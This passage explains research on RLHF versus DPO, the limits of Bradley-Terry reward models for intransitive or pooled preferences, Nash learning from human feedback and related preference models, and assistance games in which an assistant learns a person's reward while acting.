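The explanation Swamy and colleagues prefer relies on the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good answer can be much easier than producing one. Checking a completed Sudoku takes a minute, while solving it can take an hour. In RLHF, the reward model verifies answers and the policy generates them. In their maze example, a reward model needs to learn only that routes which reach the goal without crossing a wall are better than all others, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every point.

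A policy's scores contain this extra difficulty even when DPO uses them only to compare finished responses. Each token's probability has to take account of everything that could follow it. Suppose a response is two words long, and earns a reward of 2 if the words rhyme and 0 if they don't. There are ten possible second words, of which three rhyme with "cat" and none with "orange". With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, the weight on each first word is the sum of the exponentials of the rewards it can lead to:

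cat: 3 × exp(2) + 7 × exp(0) = 29.2

orange: 10 × exp(0) = 10

If these are the only two first words, the best policy starts with "cat" 74% of the time. To match that rate, the policy must account for how many rhymes each word has before it writes the second word. A reward model only has to check whether two given words rhyme.

In reinforcement learning, a Q-function scores a step and includes the value of what may follow. Computing a Q-function from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem, but turning a Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a rescaling. Swamy and colleagues therefore argue that DPO doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning to generate, even though its loss looks like that of an ordinary reward model.

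This does not explain why the reward model should need less data. If both networks can express equally many functions, classical learning theory gives them the same data requirement. Swamy and colleagues add the assumption that neural networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when the networks could represent complicated ones. Large networks often learn simple patterns with no more data than small ones, though researchers disagree about why.

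Under this hypothesis, the first stage of RLHF finds a fairly simple reward, and the second finds an optimal policy for it. RLHF therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. Another theorem supports part of this account by showing that if direct training could be restricted to the smaller set, it would give the same result as RLHF with simple rewards, provided the policy class contains every policy in that set. The theorem doesn't establish that real reward models are simple, and Swamy and colleagues know of no way to impose the restriction other than training in two stages.

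The hypothesis is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what any learner could extract from the comparisons. A learner with limited data can still do better if an earlier step has ruled out policies that fit the comparisons by accident. With unlimited comparisons this advantage should disappear, because the data would determine the right policy everywhere. In the earlier version of their paper, Swamy and colleagues report that the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as they varied the amount of data, and infer that closing it for summarisation would take far more comparisons than they had. The gap is six points in the later results, so the trend is more informative than the size of the gap.

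They also tested whether judging summaries is simpler than writing them. When choosing among several summaries written by a policy with 6.9 billion parameters, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did almost as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger reward model didn't help a small policy either, but a larger policy wrote better summaries. A small network therefore seems to be enough to judge these summaries, though a network's size is only a rough measure of how complicated a function it has learned.

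### Two tests where the advantage should vanish

If two-stage training does better because judging is easier than writing, its advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this on two such tasks with the smaller model.

In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words. Such short summaries need hardly any planning, and a policy's scores are almost as simple as a reward. GPT-4o wrote the pairs of summaries, chose the better one in each pair, and judged the final policies on 6,000 posts. The imitation model won 6.3% of comparisons against GPT-4o's reference summaries, offline DPO won 21.9%, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%. With summaries of normal length, the same online step had added almost ten percentage points.

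In the other experiment, the researchers made the reward more complicated by replacing human judgement with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a human-written reference that the models never saw. To judge perfectly by this measure, a reward model would have to know the reference summary for every post. A policy with that knowledge could copy out the reference, so writing would be no harder than judging. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further online round scored 0.352. A second epoch of offline DPO scored 0.358, so the first had not reached the highest possible score and online training had room to improve.

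Both results match the prediction, and a hypothesis that correctly predicts when an effect will disappear deserves more credit than one devised only to fit the effect. But other explanations predict the same results. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so an offline dataset may cover them well enough that fresh samples add little. With ROUGE-L, the reward model may have been inaccurate because it had no access to the references, and training against an inaccurate reward model gives no advantage, whatever the cause of its errors. Swamy and colleagues claim only that, of the six hypotheses they considered, they found the least evidence against theirs.

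### Rival accounts of the advantage

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, agree that separate reward models often predict preferences better than DPO's implicit reward, but they deny that this is because the implicit reward has to learn to generate responses.

A policy's implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one even if the policy almost never answers correctly. This is possible because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference policy's. With beta at 1, giving every correct answer a reward at least 2 higher than any incorrect one only requires making correct answers about seven times as likely, relative to incorrect ones, as they were under the reference policy. If the reference policy answers correctly once in a billion attempts, the new policy can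 meet this requirement and still answer correctly only about seven times in a billion.

Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find in general. They trained both kinds of reward on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. The separate reward model ranked 98.0% of new pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%, but the policy that defines the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

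Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends more on exact wording. A separate reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, which tends to be similar for responses with similar meanings. The implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising it for one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

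In a simple test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward got only about 2% right. The differences were smaller on realistic chat data, and they depended on what had changed between training and testing:

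| Test after training on chat data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

These results undermine the claim of Swamy and colleagues that DPO's scores predict people's preferences less well because learning them amounts to learning a generator. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't settle whether the generation-verification gap explains why the final policies differ. A policy that can recognise a Hamiltonian cycle but never find one would still perform poorly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) supports the idea that simple rewards take less data to learn. It gives a constructed case in which reward learning needs fewer comparisons than DPO, though Razin and colleagues object that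 the case relies on unusual models and a training method tailored to the answer.

The wording explanation may also account for the ROUGE-L result. ROUGE-L counts exact words, so a score that depends on exact words should be at little disadvantage. Under either explanation, a separate reward model can help, but the mathematics and code results show that it isn't always more accurate.

Another explanation is online sampling. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) study a version of DPO that has no separate reward model but collects new comparisons of the policy's own responses in each round. As the policy approaches the best one, it produces more of the responses that matter, so the next comparisons are more informative. They prove that, with enough comparisons per round, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round.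 Each tenfold cut in error therefore requires a fixed amount of extra data, whereas an offline method must, in the worst case, increase its total data 100-fold.

Kim and colleagues' proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the best policy, and that a perfectly accurate source of preferences labels every new pair. Training therefore keeps adding human information, whereas the experiments of Swamy and colleagues use only the human labels in the original dataset. The proof can't explain an advantage gained without new human labels. But it does mean that online methods generally beating offline ones is not, by itself, evidence for a separate reward model, because developers could also sample from the policy, ask people about the new responses and train on the answers directly.

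### Beyond summaries of Reddit posts

The main experiments all use one family of tasks, small models and an AI judge, GPT-4o. Its verdicts measure how good the summaries are, but they are not direct evidence of what people value. The average win rate could also rise while the policy served some people worse. The experiments are therefore better evidence about learning efficiently from comparisons than about preserving all the information in them.

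There is some evidence that judging is easier than writing in other subjective tasks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses comparisons between responses to train models in areas such as fiction, where no program can check the answer. The trained models beat the originals 54.6% of the time at 0.6 billion parameters and 75.2% at 14 billion. This is consistent with the gap between judging and writing growing with model size, but because the comparison is only with the original models, it doesn't establish that a separate reward model beats direct training. The method worked less well when it scored responses individually against a rubric instead of comparing them.

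Swamy and colleagues predict that two-stage training should have a larger advantage in long conversations and in tasks where an AI system takes many actions, because these require harder planning. They haven't tested this. For tasks where judging an answer is easier than producing one, they recommend using a limited supply of human comparisons to train the reward model.

Swamy and colleagues defend the reward model but not the Bradley-Terry assumption. In the earlier version, they say the assumption is unreasonable when developers pool comparisons from many raters, which is necessary at scale. People with different views can collectively prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of single scores can reproduce this cycle. DPO makes the same assumption, so the equivalence theorems do not resolve the problem. Swamy and colleagues suggest that pairwise preference models, which compare two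 responses without scoring each one, might evaluate responses better.

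## The case that one score per response cannot represent preferences

Some critics blame the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF and DPO share, rather than the split between reward learning and policy optimisation. They think information is lost whenever a method gives each response a single number, whether that number comes from a reward model or from the policy's own probabilities. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the general objection that methods which turn pairwise preferences into one reward, then use it to tilt the reference policy, can represent only some patterns of preference.

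These critics mostly want to keep the two stages. They would use the first to train a model that compares two responses directly, and the second to search for a policy that no other policy beats.

### What a single score rules out

If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model must give A the highest reward and C the lowest. It therefore predicts that most people prefer A to C. This property is called transitivity, and the group's preferences violate it if most people prefer C to A.

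The model also implies a stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity. If raters prefer A to B at least half the time and B to C at least half the time, they must prefer A to C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Preferences can break this condition without being circular. Suppose C contains an embarrassing spelling mistake, B is the same response with the mistake corrected, and A answers the question in a different way. Nearly everyone prefers B to C, but raters split evenly between C and A because they differ on which approach is better. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires nearly everyone to prefer B to A. This is implausible, because correcting one word would have to win over almost all the raters who preferred A's approach.

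Replacing the logistic curve with another doesn't remove the condition. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) point out in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that it holds in every model that gives each option a fixed score, adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the option with the higher total.

The Bradley-Terry model goes further and fixes exactly how often A beats C. The odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that this makes predictions very sensitive to small errors when some preferences are nearly unanimous. In their example, B beats C 2% of the time, and two training runs estimate that A beats B 98.01% and 99.99% of the time. The first run implies that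 A beats C 50% of the time. The paper gives 96% for the second, but the formula yields 99.5%. With either figure, a difference of about two percentage points in the estimate for A against B moves the prediction for A against C from an even split to near-certainty.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the list. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet when half of people love dogs and half love cats. Adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" should split the cat lovers between the two cat words and leave "dog" at 50%, but a model with this property gives each word a third.

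Comparisons of two responses can't reveal this problem, and Xu and colleagues accept that it does little harm in ordinary RLHF. It matters when annotators pick the best of several responses. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, each query offered one answer from GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and three from GPT-4, which tended to be more informative. The reward model learned to score GPT-3.5's answers higher even though a large majority of annotators favoured GPT-4's. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of people want an informative answer and pick among the three at random. Each informative answer then wins about 23% of the time and the concise one wins 30%, so the concise one gets the highest reward. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem with InstructGPT by having annotators rank the responses and then splitting each ranking into pairs. This works because the same 70% would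 rank every informative answer above the concise one.

### A cycle

Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average logistic loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that fits each pair separately. The fitted rewards would be the same if raters had no preferences at all, so they lose all the information about what the raters preferred.

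Equal rewards do not always cause value loss. Training on them leaves the policy the same as the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the probability, no other policy can beat it more than half the time. Each response is also the first choice of a third of raters, the second choice of a third and the last choice of a third, so no policy could give raters a response they rank higher on average. The outcome is worse if the reference policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. A policy that always answered C would beat it 62% of the time, and training on equal rewards would not change that.

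### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose people prefer A to B 51% of the time, A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. This could happen if B is a corrected copy of C, as in the spelling example. A is the Condorcet winner, meaning a majority prefers it to each of the other responses.

With equal numbers of comparisons, the fitted rewards are 0.69 for B, 0 for A and −0.78 for C. These rewards imply that A beats B 33% of the time, but the true figure is 51%. The fit ranks responses by average win rate, which is 51% for A and 74% for B, because B almost always beats C.

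Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the goal. A policy that always answers B loses only narrowly, 49 to 51, to one that always answers A. But the fit would still put B first if A beat each of the others 66% of the time, and the policy would then favour B even though about two-thirds of people prefer A. The ranking also depends on which pairs developers compare. If they never compared B with C, A would come first.

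The reward model could have put A first. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that some set of rewards agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This example has no cycle, so rewards in the order A, B, C would agree with every majority. Maximum likelihood doesn't produce them because it fits percentages rather than majorities.

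Liu, Long and colleagues also argue that cycles are almost unavoidable. They consider at least three labellers whose strict rankings are drawn at random from a model in which responses with higher utility tend to rank higher. As the number of responses grows, the chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast. This is less damaging than it sounds, because under this model the chance that a random person ranks one response above another is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability. The cycles arise because a small panel's majorities differ from those of the population. A single cycle among thousands of responses might also involve only bad ones, although the same paper proves that the chance that a Condorcet winner exists also falls towards zero.

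### Replacing the score with a game

In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) propose learning a pairwise preference model instead of a reward model. This model takes a prompt and two responses, y and y′, and returns the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. Developers train it as an ordinary classifier on the recorded comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough network, it could reproduce all the percentages in both examples, and its estimate for one pair wouldn't depend on which other pairs people had judged. It still averages over people, so it doesn't record who preferred what.

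Without scores, there is no highest-scoring response for the policy to aim at. Munos and colleagues treat training as a game between two policies:

find the policy that maximises, against its worst-case rival, P(policy beats rival)

Here P(policy beats rival) is the average chance that a person prefers a response from the policy to one from the rival. Either player can win 50% of the time by copying the other, so the solution is a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. It is a Nash equilibrium because when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. In the cycle, this policy gives each response a probability of one third. In the example with a majority winner, it always answers A.

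This goal can differ from maximising reward even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 2.20 and 0.69 for answers A, B and C, and a policy restricted to answering A twice as often as B. The highest average reward comes from answering A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. Always answering C gives a lower average reward but beats that mixture 50.5% of the time, because B's high reward raises the mixture's average more than its chance of winning. An unrestricted policy would answer B under either goal, so the difference matters only if real policies face similar restrictions.

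As in RLHF, developers add a KL penalty, which here applies to both players:

P(policy beats rival) − beta × KL(policy, reference policy) + beta × KL(rival, reference policy)

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an idea from economics in which players choose better options more often but not always. The equilibrium has a familiar form:

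best policy(y) = reference policy(y) × exp(P(y beats best policy) / beta) / Z

Here the response's win rate against the policy itself replaces the reward in the earlier formula. IPO also uses win rates, but against a fixed set of responses. Because the policy now appears on both sides, the formula no longer gives the policy directly, and training has to search for one that satisfies it.

The table gives the best policies for the example with a majority winner and a uniform reference policy. Each cell lists the probabilities of A, B and C.

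| Beta | Maximising the fitted reward | Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29%, 58%, 13% | 34%, 38%, 28% |
| 0.1 | 0.1%, 99.9%, 0% | 46%, 50%, 4% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 73%, 27%, 0% |

As beta falls, the reward-based policy settles on B and the Nash policy moves towards A. But the Nash policy still answers B more often than A until beta drops below about 0.08. This is because, while the policy still sometimes answers C, B gains more from beating C than A does from its narrow majority. The repair therefore works in this example only if developers let the policy move a long way from the reference policy.

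Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium respects diverse preferences better than maximising reward does. They describe three groups of people whose combined choices form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives the three responses probabilities of 30%, 35% and 35%. Maximising reward without a penalty always gives the same response, and a small change in the groups' sizes can change which one. This comparison is unfair to RLHF as developers use it, because they include a KL penalty, which changes the result. With beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF would give the responses probabilities of 34%, 33% and 32%.

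The game also does not always protect minorities. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner, meaning a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. If A beats every other response 51% of the time, the equilibrium always returns A, so the other 49% never get the answer they prefer.

### Finding the equilibrium

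The obvious way to find an equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy repeatedly learns to beat its current self. When preferences form a cycle, this may never converge. A policy that mostly answers A learns to answer C, then B, then A again. The average of all the past policies converges, but storing and sampling from many copies of a language model takes a lot of memory and compute.

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the policy play against a blend of itself and the reference policy. With a step size eta, each round has two updates, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1:

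blend(y) = policy(y)^(1 − eta × beta) × reference policy(y)^(eta × beta)

new policy(y) = blend(y) × exp(eta × P(y beats blend))

The first update pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, giving a blend of the two. The second raises the probability of responses that are preferred to the blend's. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy, not just the average, approaches the equilibrium. After T rounds with suitable step sizes, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (beta² × (T + 1)). This guarantee weakens quickly as beta falls, so lowering the bound to 0.1 takes about 80 rounds when beta is 1 and about 800,000 when beta is 0.01. The proof also assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately, which isn't possible with a neural network.

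For language models, Munos and colleagues use a reinforcement learning version. The policy writes one response, the blend writes another, and the preference model's verdict serves as the reward. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, as the judge. The reference policy's weight in the blend made a large difference:

| Opponent during training | Win rate against the RLHF policy |
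|---|---|
| The policy itself | 48.9% |
| Blend, 12.5% reference policy | 59.8% |
| Blend, 37.5% reference policy | 56.1% |
| Blend, 75% reference policy | 28.4% |
| The reference policy alone | 14.8% |

Munos and colleagues say these results don't establish that Nash learning is better than RLHF. The two methods used different learned preference models, which may have differed in quality, and the researchers didn't tune the methods thoroughly. The comparison among the Nash versions is more informative because they shared a preference model. Learning only to beat a fixed, weak opponent produced a much worse policy than learning to beat one that improved.

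Later work has tried to make self-play more reliable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that simple self-play converges with a strong KL penalty, but it may not converge otherwise. The paper proposes an algorithm that removes this requirement by solving a series of more heavily penalised games. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) samples several responses to each prompt, estimates how often each beats the policy's other responses, and makes the frequent winners more likely.

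All these methods still depend on a learned model to judge responses. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) states that a preference model trained on the initial policy's responses often performs poorly on unfamiliar ones. Reward models have the same weakness.

### A preference model with more than one number

Pairwise models, which read two responses together, are also slow because they must run once for every pair. Comparing 25 responses takes 300 runs. Their answers can also change when the two responses swap places. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, designed the General Preference Model (GPM) to avoid both problems. It gives each response a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes preferences from the embeddings, so 25 responses take 25 runs.

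In the simplest version, each response gets two numbers, such as (a1, a2) for A and (b1, b2) for B:

log-odds that A beats B = a1 × b2 − a2 × b1

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two predictions add up to 100%. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes a1 − b1, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.89 form a cycle with log-odds of 0.69 for each step, which is the two-thirds cycle. With enough numbers per response, the model can reproduce any set of pairwise percentages strictly between 0 and 100%.

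Zhang and colleagues tested this by building four sets of cyclic comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPM predicted 100% of the comparisons correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63%. No scoring system can get more than two of the three comparisons in a three-way cycle right, so the best of these reward models were close to that limit. The test shows that GPM can learn cycles, but not that ordinary preference data contain many.

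On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, GPM scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry when both used a two-billion-parameter model. With eight billion parameters, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. These gains are weak evidence that representing people's preferences takes more than one score per response. Each RewardBench item pairs a correct response with an incorrect one, so a good enough single score could get every item right. GPM's extra numbers may have helped the smaller model learn for some other reason.

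The effect on final policies is less clear. Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with each kind of preference model, and GPT-4-turbo compared the trained models' responses with its own in the AlpacaEval 2.0 test. GPM produced a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. But judges in this test tend to favour long answers, and after a correction for length GPM did worse in 10 of the 12. In one case it raised the uncorrected win rate from 44.2% to 48.3%, while the corrected rate fell from 42.2% to 37.7%. Much of GPM's apparent advantage may therefore have come from longer answers.

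Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify a weakness in GPM itself. For any fixed number of dimensions, there are cycles that it can't represent together with a further response that beats everything in the cycle. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward back in:

log-odds that A beats B = (r(A) − r(B)) + cyclic part

The argument relies on a theorem that any set of pairwise log-odds splits into a part that rewards can explain and a purely cyclic remainder. In the example with a majority winner, the reward part puts B first by about 1.5. The cyclic part then adds about 1.5 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A, which restores A's narrow lead. Preferences can therefore have a strong cyclic component even when the majorities are transitive.

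Huang and colleagues train the policy mainly on the reward part at first and bring in the cyclic part later. Their two-billion-parameter model improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about 1.2 percentage points, and the resulting policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, well above SPPO with either Bradley-Terry or GPM. These results suggest that a single score captures much of what a preference model has to represent, and that modelling the rest brings a modest gain.

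### How often people break the conditions

Researchers disagree about how common intransitive preferences are in people. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that evidence consistently demonstrates them. However, they cite three works published between 1954 and 1970, one of which is a magazine column about dice. Munos and colleagues more cautiously say that researchers have long studied the question.

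Ordinary preference data can't settle whether one score per response can represent preferences. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) note in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that each response typically appears in only one comparison. Finding a cycle requires comparing all three pairs among the same three responses, and measuring strong stochastic transitivity requires many judgements of each pair.

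Developers who look for conflicting preference labels do find some. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes clusters of inconsistent labels over similar prompts and responses, including cycles. Its developers treat the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation to these data, and correct or give less weight to labels that conflict with a reward model checked against human judgements. This may remove mistakes, but it could also remove real disagreement that a single score can't represent.

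The clearest human evidence comes from moral dilemmas. Chawla and colleagues analysed data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a runaway car should sacrifice. They modelled people's choices as a mixture of three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favoured people of high status such as doctors and executives, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. This is evidence that one dataset can contain several value systems, which can make people's combined preferences inconsistent even when each person's are consistent. The study doesn't measure how often people's preferences between chatbot responses violate the Bradley-Terry model.

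### How often AI judges break them

The evidence about AI judges is more direct, because researchers can ask a model about the same pair many times. Chawla and colleagues had seven open-weight models judge jokes, answer Moral Machine dilemmas, and compare city populations and isotope half-lives. Each of the four tasks had 50 items, and the models compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the prompt.

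In almost every combination of model and task, the model's choices violated strong stochastic transitivity more than random noise around a single ranking could explain. The violations remained among comparisons with the same wording and order. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

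A mixture of several rankings usually predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. But the models were also inconsistent about facts. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st in its main ranking and third in some others. A violation by an AI judge can therefore reflect persistent confusion rather than a conflict between values.

When AI systems supply the comparisons for RLHF, a Bradley-Terry reward model averages over the AI judge's inconsistencies as well as any human ones. Results from AI judges therefore matter in that case, although they aren't evidence about people.

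### When a single score may be enough

Sun and colleagues reply that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, not predict percentages. If developers sample several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, they will keep the same one after any transformation of the rewards that preserves their order. Sun and colleagues therefore propose dropping the Bradley-Terry formula and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs and found the classifier effective and more flexible.

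The argument is weaker for training with a KL penalty, which also uses the size of the rewards. Replacing rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with 4, 1 and 0 leaves the order unchanged, but with beta at 1 and a uniform reference policy, it raises the best policy's probability of the top response from 67% to 94%. The reply also assumes that a correct order exists, which is false when preferences form a cycle. And the classifier wouldn't rank A first in the example with a majority winner, because it would learn each response's average win rate, and B's is the highest.

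Ye and colleagues keep the single score but help fit it with a more flexible preference model, which predicts how people would judge extra pairs of responses. These predictions make the fitted reward less sensitive to the particular comparisons in the data. On a public dataset of helpful and harmless responses, 77% to 81% of the resulting policy's responses beat those of the baselines. In their theory, the improvement comes from lower variance, and the error from using the wrong kind of reward remains. A policy can therefore improve a great deal even if the single score is wrong, which suggests that limited data may often cause more harm than the Bradley-Terry assumption.

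A further defence comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works well when it seems to violate basic criteria for voting systems. Condorcet consistency requires a method to rank the Condorcet winner first, if there is one. This is the option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Pairwise majority consistency requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of options, if such a ranking exists.

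They prove that reward modelling meets both criteria when each pair has only one label, as is usual in practice. Every recorded preference is then 100% or 0%, so a response can't gain from winning one comparison by a wider margin than another. If several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by replacing the individual judgements with the majority's choice. In the example with a majority winner, A would then have two wins, B one and C none, and the reward model would rank A first.

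The guarantee for single labels applies to the labels in the dataset, not to the population's preferences. If 51% of people prefer A to each of two other responses, one randomly chosen rater per pair will pick A both times only 26% of the time. Majority voting fixes this only with enough votes. With a 51% majority, developers would need nearly 7,000 judgements of A against B for a 95% chance that the vote reflects the true majority.

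## The case against fixing the reward before the system acts

Even with pairwise preference models or better-fitted rewards, developers still decide what counts as a good response before they train the policy to produce one. Some critics think this order is the mistake, whatever form the reward takes. Comparisons never settle everything about what people want, and a user may want something that no labeller could have anticipated. On this view, a policy that maximises a fixed reward gains nothing by finding out more about what the user wants, keeping its options open, or treating what the user does next as evidence about the reward. Developers can train several reward models and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty about the reward, but this doesn't give the policy a way to reduce that uncertainty.

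The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley (CHAI, 2020) proposes machines that have no fixed, known objective and keep receiving information about people's preferences while they run. It expects such machines to act cautiously, defer to people and let people switch them off.

### Assistance games

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from someone's behaviour, much as RLHF infers one from comparisons. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected that inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as doing a task alone while a machine watches. Making coffee efficiently, for example, is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare coffee is. A teacher would explain things, and a good learner would ask questions and try the task.

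They modelled this as a game between a person and an assistant. Researchers now call it an assistance game, and it has these parts:

- a set of situations, and rules for how the players' actions change them
- a set of actions for the person and another for the assistant
- reward parameters, written theta, which describe what the person wants and which only the person knows
- a reward that depends on the situation, both actions and theta, and that both players receive
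- a starting probability for each possible theta, known to both players.

Both players try to maximise the same quantity:

average over theta of the total of R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; theta)

Later rewards may count for less than earlier ones. The assistant's actions can depend on everything it has seen so far, but not on theta. The person teaches and the assistant learns because the pair earn more when the assistant knows more about theta, not because the rules require it.

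In one example, a paperclip is worth theta to a person and a staple is worth 1 − theta, where theta is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the assistant watches, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An assistant that learned nothing from watching should make 50 of each, for a value of 50, because 90 of one kind would be worth only 45 on average. If the person makes whichever item they value more, the assistant can make 90 of that item, for an average value of 67.5.

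The person can sometimes do better by teaching the assistant. When theta is 0.49, staples are slightly more valuable, so a person who ignored the assistant would make two staples, worth 1.02. The assistant would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, and the assistant infers that the two are almost equally valuable, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02, but the assistant's output is worth 4.1 more.

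Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The assistant learned more from a teacher who chose instructive routes than from one who went straight to the highest reward. It also did best when it assumed a moderate kappa, which measures how reliably choices follow utilities. If the assistant assumes choices are random, it learns nothing from them, and if it assumes they are perfect, too many rewards explain the same route.

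Another of their results limits the objection to RLHF. Once the assistant can learn nothing more, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards that remain possible. If it has concluded that theta is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/3, it should act as though theta were 1/6. The result carries over to RLHF's objective because the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward. When a policy gives one response and the exchange ends, replacing the uncertainty with a single number therefore does no harm, provided that the number is the average, which a Bradley-Terry fit need not produce. The order of learning and acting matters only when the policy could still find out more.

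### Planning to find out more

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two designs to show what a system could gain by learning about the reward while it acts. In reward learning, one module infers what the person wants and passes its conclusion, which may be a probability distribution over rewards, to a second module that chooses actions. In assistance, a single module does both, so it can plan actions that help it learn about the reward.

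Shah explained the difference on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with the example of a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, the robot can't reach her, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that she wants apple, 25% blueberry and 15% cherry. The right pie is worth 10 points to her and the wrong one is worth nothing. She loses 1 point for answering a question and 2 points for having to wait for the pie because the robot started late.

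| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Bake an apple pie now | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start baking | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Make the crust now, ask Alice when she gets home, then add the filling | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the robot bakes an apple pie now, it is acting on the most likely reward. Acting on the average reward leads to the same choice, since a blueberry pie would be worth 2.5 on average and a cherry pie 1.5. A robot that can ask questions but must finish learning before it acts can get at most 7. To get 9, it has to start work before it has an answer, relying on getting one later. Asking isn't always best, because if the robot were 95% sure that Alice wanted apple, baking at once would be worth 9.5.

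*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends similar behaviour for any agent that is unsure of its reward. The agent should start on plans that may have large effects, but pause for more information before an action that would stop it from pursuing the other possible rewards, as adding the filling would for the robot.

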